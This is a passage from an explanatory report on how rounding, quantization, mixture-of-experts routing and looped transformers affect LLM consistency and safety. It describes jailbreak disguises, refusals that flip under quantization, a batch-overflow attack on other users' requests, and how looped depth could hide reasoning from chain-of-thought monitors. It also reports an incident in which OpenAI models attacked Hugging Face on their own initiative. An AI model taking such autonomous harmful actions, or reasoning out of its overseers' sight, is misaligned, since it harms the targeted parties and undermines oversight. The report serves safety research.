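The 9.15-point figure is less alarming than it looks because AIME has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points. The variation in response length is harder to dismiss. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the chat models only 2,048, which gave the reasoning models' responses more room to diverge, but the higher limit alone cannot explain a more than fortyfold difference in variation.

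Near-ties between the most likely next words seem to be common in reasoning. At one point in a reasoning model's answer, one setup gave *know* a probability of 49.75% and *have* 43.91%. Another setup gave *have* 46.65% and *know* 46.64%, so the model wrote *have* instead of *know*. In BF16, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged somewhere across the 12 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

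Using FP32 throughout nearly solves the problem but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model needed 34% less memory than with full FP32. Testers who cannot change the format can instead average over many randomly sampled answers. For the same reasoning model in BF16, the variation between setups on AIME was 1.72 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.37 points with 64.

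### The same hardware with different formats

Du and colleagues switched six models with up to 7 billion parameters from BF16 to FP16 on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text. Repeated runs within one format gave identical text, as did two FP32 runs of TinyLlama, so the differences came from the formats and not from random variation in the processor.

Outputs with different text often have the same practical result. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in the two formats for only 26.2% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but its two programs either both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6% of the problems.

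The mathematics results were less reassuring. Of 100 problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The number format therefore changed the outcome for 19 problems, but a developer who compared only the total scores, 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, would conclude that it made no difference. Qwen2.5-3B also got most of the problems wrong in both formats. Llama 3.2 3B, which solved about two thirds of them with its normal chat format, changed its outcome on only 2%.

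Since most changes happen at near-ties, Du and colleagues tried recalculating only the final matrix multiplication in FP32, and only when the leading token was ahead by less than 0.001. This affected about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. On the mathematics problems, the share of TinyLlama answers that were identical in both formats rose from 41% to 63%. Recalculating at every step was slower, and the share rose only to 60% because the scores also changed at steps that had been safe.

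The repair helped less as the batch grew and stopped helping at eight prompts, which is a small batch for a busy server. At that size, the two runs' hidden states already differed too much by the final layer for a correction at the end to help.

### How other users' requests affect an answer

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to how a GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this explanation. The company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But changing the number of rows processed together changed the result for the first row.

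On a real server, the number of rows depends on how many people are using it, because the server groups requests from different users into a batch to use its processor efficiently. A large batch gives every core whole sums to calculate, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The number of other users' requests can therefore change the answer, although their contents do not affect it.

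To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the processor is, but the batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

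This experiment strongly supports the batch-size explanation, at least for a single server. Yuan and colleagues also changed the type and number of GPUs, which can alter the order of addition for other reasons. So using batch-invariant kernels would not necessarily make one server's output match the output of different hardware.

Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable but slow the model down. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones, though Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same idea for SGLang, a widely used serving program. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request, even when nobody needs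 a repeatable answer. Processing each request alone would also make answers repeatable, but the server could then handle far fewer requests.

Rounding can affect training too. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, the second learns from answers that a slightly different model produced. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab left this mismatch uncorrected, and the reward collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the two programs gave identical results, and also when the company applied a standard statistical correction.

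### Would repeatable answers make models safer?

Repeatable answers make faults easier to investigate, since an engineer can reproduce the exact output a user reported. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeatable answers can also give false confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so a tester who looks at one fixed answer per prompt will miss rare but dangerous ones. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, a single run at temperature zero will probably show nothing wrong, while 100 random samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

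This is a good argument against testing only at temperature zero. It is a weaker argument against batch-invariant kernels, because a program can still sample tokens at random from the probabilities they produce. Rounding is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because it mainly changes the output when the top tokens are nearly tied, and so reveals little about answers with a low but real probability. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from a stable distribution of outputs, and consider the second more important. Making the arithmetic consistent and then sampling many answers would serve both aims.

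### Do rounding errors change refusals?

Whether a model refuses a harmful request often depends on the first few words of its reply. If two candidate words are nearly tied at that point, a rounding error could decide whether the model helps. There is little direct evidence of this, especially for large models.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct test of batch effects. Kadadekar ran the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32 at temperature zero on three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. According to an automatic scorer, the batch size changed 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In the rest, the model had reworded its refusal or other answer, or the scorer had made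 some other mistake. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

In a larger test with 15 models, the apparent concentration of changes on safety prompts also disappeared. Results for these prompts changed about as often as results for other prompts, at rates from zero to 2.39% depending on the model. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the unsafe direction by 159 to 81. In a separate test that varied the other prompts in the batch, 28 of 31 changes went in the unsafe direction, but the test was too small to detect an overall effect below 4.7 percentage points. These results don't suggest that batching consistently makes models less safe.

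Kadadekar's last experiment gives the best evidence about the cause. It reran 55 prompts whose results had changed in the first study. With ordinary kernels, 22 results changed, all on safety prompts, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This confirms that the order of addition can change whether a model refuses, although it rarely does, and the test covered only the three small models.

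Evidence about changing from one 16-bit format to another is even more limited. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports inputs that a model refuses in one format and answers in another. The researchers searched for such inputs deliberately, so their results don't show how often this happens with ordinary requests.

More researchers have studied quantization, which cuts precision much further by storing numbers in 8 bits or fewer. The results vary widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on harmful requests of 88.9% in BF16, 89.7% in an 8-bit format and 88.5% in a 4-bit one, differences small enough to be due to chance. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen2.5-7B from FP16 to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate on unethical medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Its accuracy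 on medical questions held up better than that of any other model tested, so good accuracy after quantization does not guarantee that a model will refuse as often as before.

Developers can also quantize the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, to save memory in long conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 520 harmful requests. The table gives the paper's figures for the percentage of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance.

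| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 |

The effect is small at 8 bits, and every model fails at 2 bits. In between, the outcome depends on the model. A model's overall refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while the requests it refuses change. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B refused 61.9% of the requests, compared with 63.1% originally, but it complied with 15.2% of those it had previously refused, so it must have started refusing nearly as many others.

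It remains unclear whether quantization harms refusals in a special way or whether any disturbance of the same size would do so. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that the results of earlier audits conflict even on the direction of the effect, and that none compared quantization with a different kind of disturbance of matched size.

### ChatGPT in February 2024

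On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving answers with invented words and unfinished sentences. One developer, quoted by NDTV, complained of "meaningless words followed by a bizarre list". According to its status page, OpenAI started investigating late that evening, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

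OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the model's gibberish answers to an optimisation that introduced a bug at the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose slightly wrong numbers, which corresponded to the wrong words. In more technical terms, inference kernels "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". OpenAI did not say whether the kernels had overflowed, lost precision or contained an ordinary programming mistake. Ordinary rounding is an unlikely cause, since it usually swaps one plausible word for another and would not turn whole answers into gibberish.

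### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models had longer-lasting and less obvious problems. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and at its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

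The third fault involved number formats. When Claude generates text, the sampling program keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to reach a total probability of, say, 99%, and draws one at random. The model calculated these probabilities in 16-bit numbers (BF16), but the TPU works natively in 32-bit numbers (FP32). To save time, the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor, converted some operations to FP32. Different operations could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list.

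Rounding can cause a program to discard the most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.4000 in FP32, which rounds to about 0.4004 in BF16. At temperature zero, a program might take the highest probability as its cutoff and keep only tokens that reach it. If it reads the cutoff from the BF16 copy but applies it to the FP32 copy, the token is discarded because 0.4000 is below 0.4004.

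Anthropic first noticed tokens disappearing at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix what they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug, in the approximate top-k operation that the software used to find the most likely tokens. This operation returns the k highest-scoring tokens quickly but can make occasional errors among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

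The fault was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and the technology news site InfoQ (2025) reported that this lasted almost two weeks. It probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

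Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline users reported. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token partway through an answer may not change the final score. The company also admitted that its evaluations were not sensitive enough. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with a routine change to load balancing that day.

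Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the deployed system.

Both companies described a loss of quality rather than dangerous answers. But the Claude fault shows that a model can pass a safety evaluation while the software is choosing the wrong tokens. Such an evaluation would be no better at detecting a fault that occasionally removed the first word of a refusal.

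Similar complaints can have different causes. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported six weeks of declining quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company traced the decline to three product changes, including one to the model's reasoning effort. The weights and the API were unaffected, so the decline was not caused by a fault in the model's arithmetic.

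### Is serving software part of the architecture?

The number format is part of a model's design, but kernels, batch sizes and compilers are part of the software that runs it. Companies can run the same weights on different software, so a bug in that software is not an architectural failure in the strict sense.

Rounding errors are harder to attribute to a single cause, because answers vary only when a coarse number format is combined with a changing order of addition. Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated the variation by using FP32 while the order still changed. Thinking Machines Lab eliminated it by fixing the order without moving to a more precise format. Neither the model's design nor the serving software is therefore the sole cause.

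Overflow, rounding and plain bugs can produce similar symptoms, but different changes remove them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | A result is too large for the format | A format with more range, or smaller intermediate values |
| Varying output from rounding | Small errors change with the order of addition | A more precise format, or a fixed order |
| Plain bug | The program does not carry out the intended calculation | Corrected code, in the same format |

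Some of these remedies conflict. Switching from FP16 to BF16 prevents most overflows but makes rounding errors about eight times as large. Fixing the order of addition makes the errors repeatable but no smaller. If a rounding error causes a model to answer a harmful request, the model will then do so every time, which at least makes the failure possible to find in testing.

Training also affects how often rounding changes the output, because it determines how close the leading tokens' scores are. Du and colleagues found that reasoning models gave identical text in the two formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often than chat models of the same size. Safety training that gave refusals a larger lead over compliance would presumably make rounding less likely to overturn them, though none of these studies tested that.

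By these criteria, the ChatGPT incident looks most like a plain bug, since the kernels failed only in certain configurations. The Claude fault involved both a mismatch between formats and a bug in the approximate top-k operation. Anthropic's fix changed both the operation and the precision, so its success does not show how much each problem contributed.

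## Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the usual feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets designers add parameters without adding much computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion for any one token, because each router picks 8 of 384 experts.

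Routing creates two possible safety problems. Safety training can change which experts the router selects while leaving unsafe experts mostly unchanged. In some systems, one user's request can also affect which experts process another user's request.

### How a router chooses

The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives a score sᵢ for each expert i. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights with a softmax, and adds the experts' weighted outputs to x:

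y = x + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Both sums run over the chosen experts only, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k is 2. The router picks the first two and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are (4, 0) and (0, 10), the weighted sum is about (2.9, 2.7).

Now suppose a slightly different prompt raises the third score from 0.9 to 1.1. The third expert replaces the second, with a weight of 0.29. If its output is (0, −10), the sum becomes (2.8, −2.9). The small change in one score reverses the sign of the second entry. Rounding errors can have the same effect when two scores are nearly tied.

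Designers choose the number of experts and k, the number of experts used for each token, while training sets the router's matrix and the experts' weights. Li points out that an expert gets no gradient from a token the router doesn't send to it. If the router sends an expert no tokens from the safety examples, safety training leaves that expert's weights unchanged.

### A shortcut in safety training

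Safety training can teach a mixture-of-experts model to refuse a disguised harmful request in two ways. It can correct the expert that contributes to the harmful answer, or it can adjust the router to send the request to other experts. The training objective rewards the refusal either way, but if only the router changes, a differently worded request might still reach the uncorrected expert.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut and propose a training method, RASA, to prevent it. They start with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one, known as a jailbreak. For each expert, they calculate

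Δ = P(active | disguised) − P(active | plain)

where P is the share of prompts for which the router uses the expert. An expert that is active for 40% of the disguised prompts and 15% of the plain ones has a Δ of 0.25. RASA selects the 10–15% of experts with the highest values.

Training then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests. The second freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones.

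Liang and colleagues tested for the shortcut by training OLMoE, a small open model, either with RASA or with ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. They then forced each trained model to use the original model's expert choices while reading the prompt. If training had corrected the experts, the model should have stayed safe. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses to three kinds of jailbreak.

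| Disguise | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Much of the safety gained through full fine-tuning disappeared when the model used the old routing. Some remained, so full fine-tuning must also have made the experts themselves safer.

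The test is easier for RASA, which deliberately keeps the routing close to the original. Full fine-tuning had shifted the routing five to nine times as far, so restoring the old choices disturbed that model more. Full fine-tuning also reduced the use of the selected experts by only 15–18%, so disguised requests still usually reached them. The results show that the fully fine-tuned model depended on its new routing, but not that it simply avoided the unsafe experts.

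Full fine-tuning also made OLMoE worse at mathematics. The original model solved 62% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the fine-tuned versions solved between 1% and 37%, depending on the jailbreak used in training. Gentler safety training might rely less on routing.

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that a router can make a model much safer without changing its experts. They added small trainable modules to Mistral-7B as experts and trained them only on harmful answers. They then froze these experts and trained a router on 800 safe answers. The share of safe responses rose from 17.4% for the base model to 90.8% for the version with the most experts. Because the experts were added to an ordinary model, the result shows what routing can do but not how often standard safety training relies on it.

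### Are the selected experts responsible?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were necessary by restoring their original weights after RASA training. The share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%, but most of those experts had no changes to undo because RASA trains only the selected ones. The test confirms that the new refusals depend on the retrained experts, but it is weaker evidence that those experts caused the original harmful answers.

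Moving the retrained experts into the original model raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so the retrained experts produce most of the improvement even without the retrained router.

The most informative ablation replaced the experts RASA selects for training with randomly chosen ones. The random experts blocked the jailbreak used in training just as well, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded sensitive was 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA. Choosing the right experts therefore seems to matter more for avoiding needless refusals than for blocking the jailbreak.

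Liang and colleagues argue that the random experts succeed mainly by disturbing the routing, which would be another form of the shortcut. Forcing those models to use the old routing would test this explanation.

The selection method has some independent support from a second method, which uses gradients to estimate each expert's contribution. Between 58% and 66% of the experts chosen by either method were chosen by both, compared with about 7% expected by chance.

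Other ablations removed one of the two training steps. Without expert training, the share of harmless responses to the altered-character jailbreak fell from 100% to 18%. Without router training, the model still blocked that jailbreak, but needless refusals rose by 12 points. Training the selected experts and the router at the same time worked almost as well as alternating between them.

### RASA's results on other models and jailbreaks

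When Liang and colleagues trained on all three jailbreaks together, harmless responses reached 98–100% in OLMoE and rose from 4–9% to 100% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. General benchmark scores stayed about the same or rose. Needless refusals increased from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen, where full fine-tuning had raised them to 50–97%.

Training on one jailbreak often gave little protection against another. After training on persuasion alone, Qwen gave harmless responses to all the persuasion prompts but to only 6% of those with nested stories. The experts selected for different jailbreaks overlap only partly, which may help explain the weak protection.

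RASA was also less effective against jailbreaks carried out over long conversations. Versions adapted to conversations raised the share of harmless responses to a fixed set of these jailbreaks from 18% to 68% in OLMoE and from 6% to 76% in Qwen. But OLMoE still responded harmlessly to only 45–55% of attacks that adapted to its replies. Liang and colleagues did not test the largest mixture-of-experts models.

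### Concentration depends on the design

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured how much routing differs between harmful and harmless prompts in three models. They compared expert use over the last five tokens of 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives the entropy of these differences, measured without a system prompt. A low value means a few experts account for most of the difference.

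| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Mixtral has the least concentrated pattern. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when a model has only a few large experts, each must handle a wider range of text. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of experts.

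In the other two models, much of the concentration disappears when the count includes every chosen expert. Counting only the top expert is misleading for gpt-oss-20b, where its weight is just 1.1 times that of the fourth. Where safety behaviour depends on a few experts, researchers have exploited that concentration in attacks.

The shortcut does not seem to require concentrated routing. When Liang and colleagues repeated their test on Mixtral, restoring the old routing after full fine-tuning reduced harmless responses by about 40 percentage points, much as in OLMoE.

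### When requests compete for an expert

Early mixture-of-experts systems gave each expert a fixed number of places in a batch, which made the computation easier to organise. For a batch of T tokens and E experts, the number of places per expert is

capacity = c · T · k / E

The fraction Tk/E is the number of tokens each expert would receive if the router spread them evenly, and c is the capacity factor. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives 2 as a common value for c. A popular expert can still fill up, in which case the system drops the extra tokens and they continue through the model without that expert's contribution.

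In a batch of eight tokens with four experts, k = 1 and c = 1, each expert has two places. If one user's tokens come first and take both places in an expert, another user's token cannot use that expert, even if the router scored it highest for that token. The token could have used the expert if the first user's request had left a place free, so one user's text has affected another user's answer, although neither can see the other's request.

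Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed in a small experiment that an attacker could deliberately change the answer to another user's request by filling up the experts it needed. The attack works only if the experts have limited capacity, the two requests share a batch, the attacker's tokens get their places first, and the lost expert matters enough to affect the answer. The standard version of Mixtral has no capacity limit and was not vulnerable, and Hayes and colleagues doubted that the attack was practical.

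Randomizing the order of requests makes the effect harder to control but does not remove it. Raising the capacity makes overflow rarer. With a capacity factor of c = E/k, every expert has room for the whole batch, so overflow is impossible. That factor is 4 for Mixtral but 48 for Kimi K2, which would leave most of the places empty.

Most current large systems avoid the problem with dropless routing, which lets the number of tokens per expert vary. Li describes dropless routing as part of the most common design in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also runs on batch-invariant kernels.

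Some systems still use capacity limits. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes a system for Apple devices that may drop some tokens when an expert is full. A personal device usually serves one person, so tokens would mostly compete for space with others from the same prompt. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) uses limits during training but removes them when the model runs.

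### Sharing experts to save time

Newer methods for speeding up models can make one request depend on others in its batch, even without a capacity limit. Each token uses only a few experts, but a batch may need most of them, and the processor has to load each one from memory. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens used 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 used 95%. To reduce this loading, some methods encourage tokens in the same batch to share experts, so the experts used for one request can depend on the other requests.

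*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) limits how much other requests can affect a token's routing. The method assigns each token a few of its highest-scoring experts regardless of the batch, then fills the remaining places with experts that the system has already loaded for other tokens.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) describes a method without that guarantee. The method estimates how much the layer's output would change without each expert, adds these estimates over the whole batch, and loads only the experts with the highest totals. Even a token's first-choice expert can therefore be left out if it matters little to the rest of the batch. The system then sends the token to the next loaded expert on its list.

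How much accuracy drops depends on how few experts the system loads. With a generous limit, BASE ran Qwen3-30B-A3B 60% faster and kept the model's average score on eight benchmarks within 0.4 points of normal. Abbasi and colleagues found that Opportunistic Expert Activation with a tight limit lowered the average from 82.5 to 43.0. BASE scored 29.5 points higher than the best competing method.

These eight benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they give no evidence about refusals. If a model's refusals depend on particular experts, the system could leave those experts out when a batch rarely needs them. Testing the same harmful requests in different batches would show whether this happens.

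### What a dense model would share

A dense model, which has no router and uses all its weights for every token, would share some of these problems. It could learn the same harmful information from the same training text, and jailbreaks also work on dense models. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training taught dense models to refuse, but the refusals failed under new attacks. Dense models, like mixtures of experts, can therefore satisfy a safety objective while keeping the underlying behaviour.

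A dense model has no experts to route between, so it could not satisfy the objective by sending a request to different ones. Its tokens also could not compete for places in an expert, or lose a place because routing was decided across the whole batch. Rounding could still make its output vary with batch size.

The shortcut comes from both architecture and training. The router makes it possible, but RASA greatly reduced the dependence on new routing without changing the architecture. Competition for experts has less to do with training, because a company can remove it by changing the capacity limit or the selection rule while keeping the same weights.

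None of these studies compared a mixture of experts with a dense model trained on the same data. Li recommends comparing mixture-of-experts designs using the same training text, optimiser and number of active parameters. Researchers could similarly give a dense model and a mixture of experts the same safety training, then test both on jailbreaks absent from that training. If safety dropped more in the mixture of experts, that would be good evidence that routing adds to the problem.

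## Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

A design choice can also make a model harder to supervise without causing any fault in its output. According to a press report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers several times for each token. In September 2026, safety researchers said they feared this would lead Astra or its successors to do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, though they did not point to any malfunction.

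Developers monitor the written chain of thought of reasoning models for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's Mark Chen was a co-author, as were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Geoffrey Irving, who all commented on Astra a year later.

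### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, the tech publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", a design also known as a looped transformer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the claim came from an anonymous source. He quotes Greenblatt's first reaction, which was that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

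Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless", as Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (2026). Wildeford pointed to an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

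A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model has to perform one after another. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but attributed this to causes other than architecture.

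Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Several experts made a similar point to Kahn, saying they worried more about the precedent Astra set than about its own reasoning.

### How a looped transformer works

Raschka, a researcher who writes about model architectures, explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The token vectors first pass through 22 layers, each with its own weights. An ordinary transformer would then score the candidates for the next token, but Nanbeige first runs the vectors through the same 22 layers again. It produces a token after 44 layers of computation, using only 22 layers of weights.

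Because it loops its layers, Nanbeige stores about half as many weights as a 44-layer model, not counting the embedding and output tables, but does about as much computation per token. It also stores separate attention keys and values for each pass. Sharing them between the two passes halved this storage but made the model worse. Adding a third pass improved the model only slightly and slowed training.

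Other looped models go deeper. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. When the loop runs 64 times, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers. Some designs let the number of loops vary from token to token, so harder tokens get more computation.

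Developers have an economic reason to use looping. Raschka describes experiments that ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, keeping the computation per token, total parameters and attention storage about the same as in a conventional model. The researchers estimated that the looped model needed 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text as well as the conventional one.

The safety concern follows from how information moves through a transformer. In an ordinary transformer, results pass from earlier layers to later ones, and from earlier tokens to later tokens. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input.

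Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and one layer can do one step. A 50-layer model can do 50 steps before it has to write something, so it needs four tokens, and a monitor can read the first three as intermediate results. If the model runs its layers four times per token, it can do all 200 steps and write only the answer. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but the example shows how more loops reduce the need for written steps, though a looped model can still write a chain of thought.

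### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much hidden reasoning a design allows by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. They chose not to count layers because "layer" has no precise definition and some layers do more work in sequence than others.

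A model can be treated as a circuit made of simple operations called gates. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. This is how many steps have to happen in sequence, even with unlimited processors working in parallel.

Different circuits can compute the same function. The depth of a model f with S parameters is therefore the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

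Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The minimum covers only circuits of size at most polynomial in S. Without this limit, a huge lookup table could replace a long calculation and make it appear shallow.

The last step is to mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation between one readable point and the next.

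Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two gates can each add a pair at the same time and a third then adds the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to set negative results to zero. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add the four products and one to set negative results to zero. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add the four products. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

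The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might exist that nobody has found. The length of the text has little effect on the bounds, and doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

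### How depth grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in designs that pass information between tokens in other ways. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without first choosing a word. The table gives each design's growth rate for L layers, vectors of D numbers, T tokens and K latent thoughts. The last column illustrates these rates with L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 65,536 and K = 10,000. It uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

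| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
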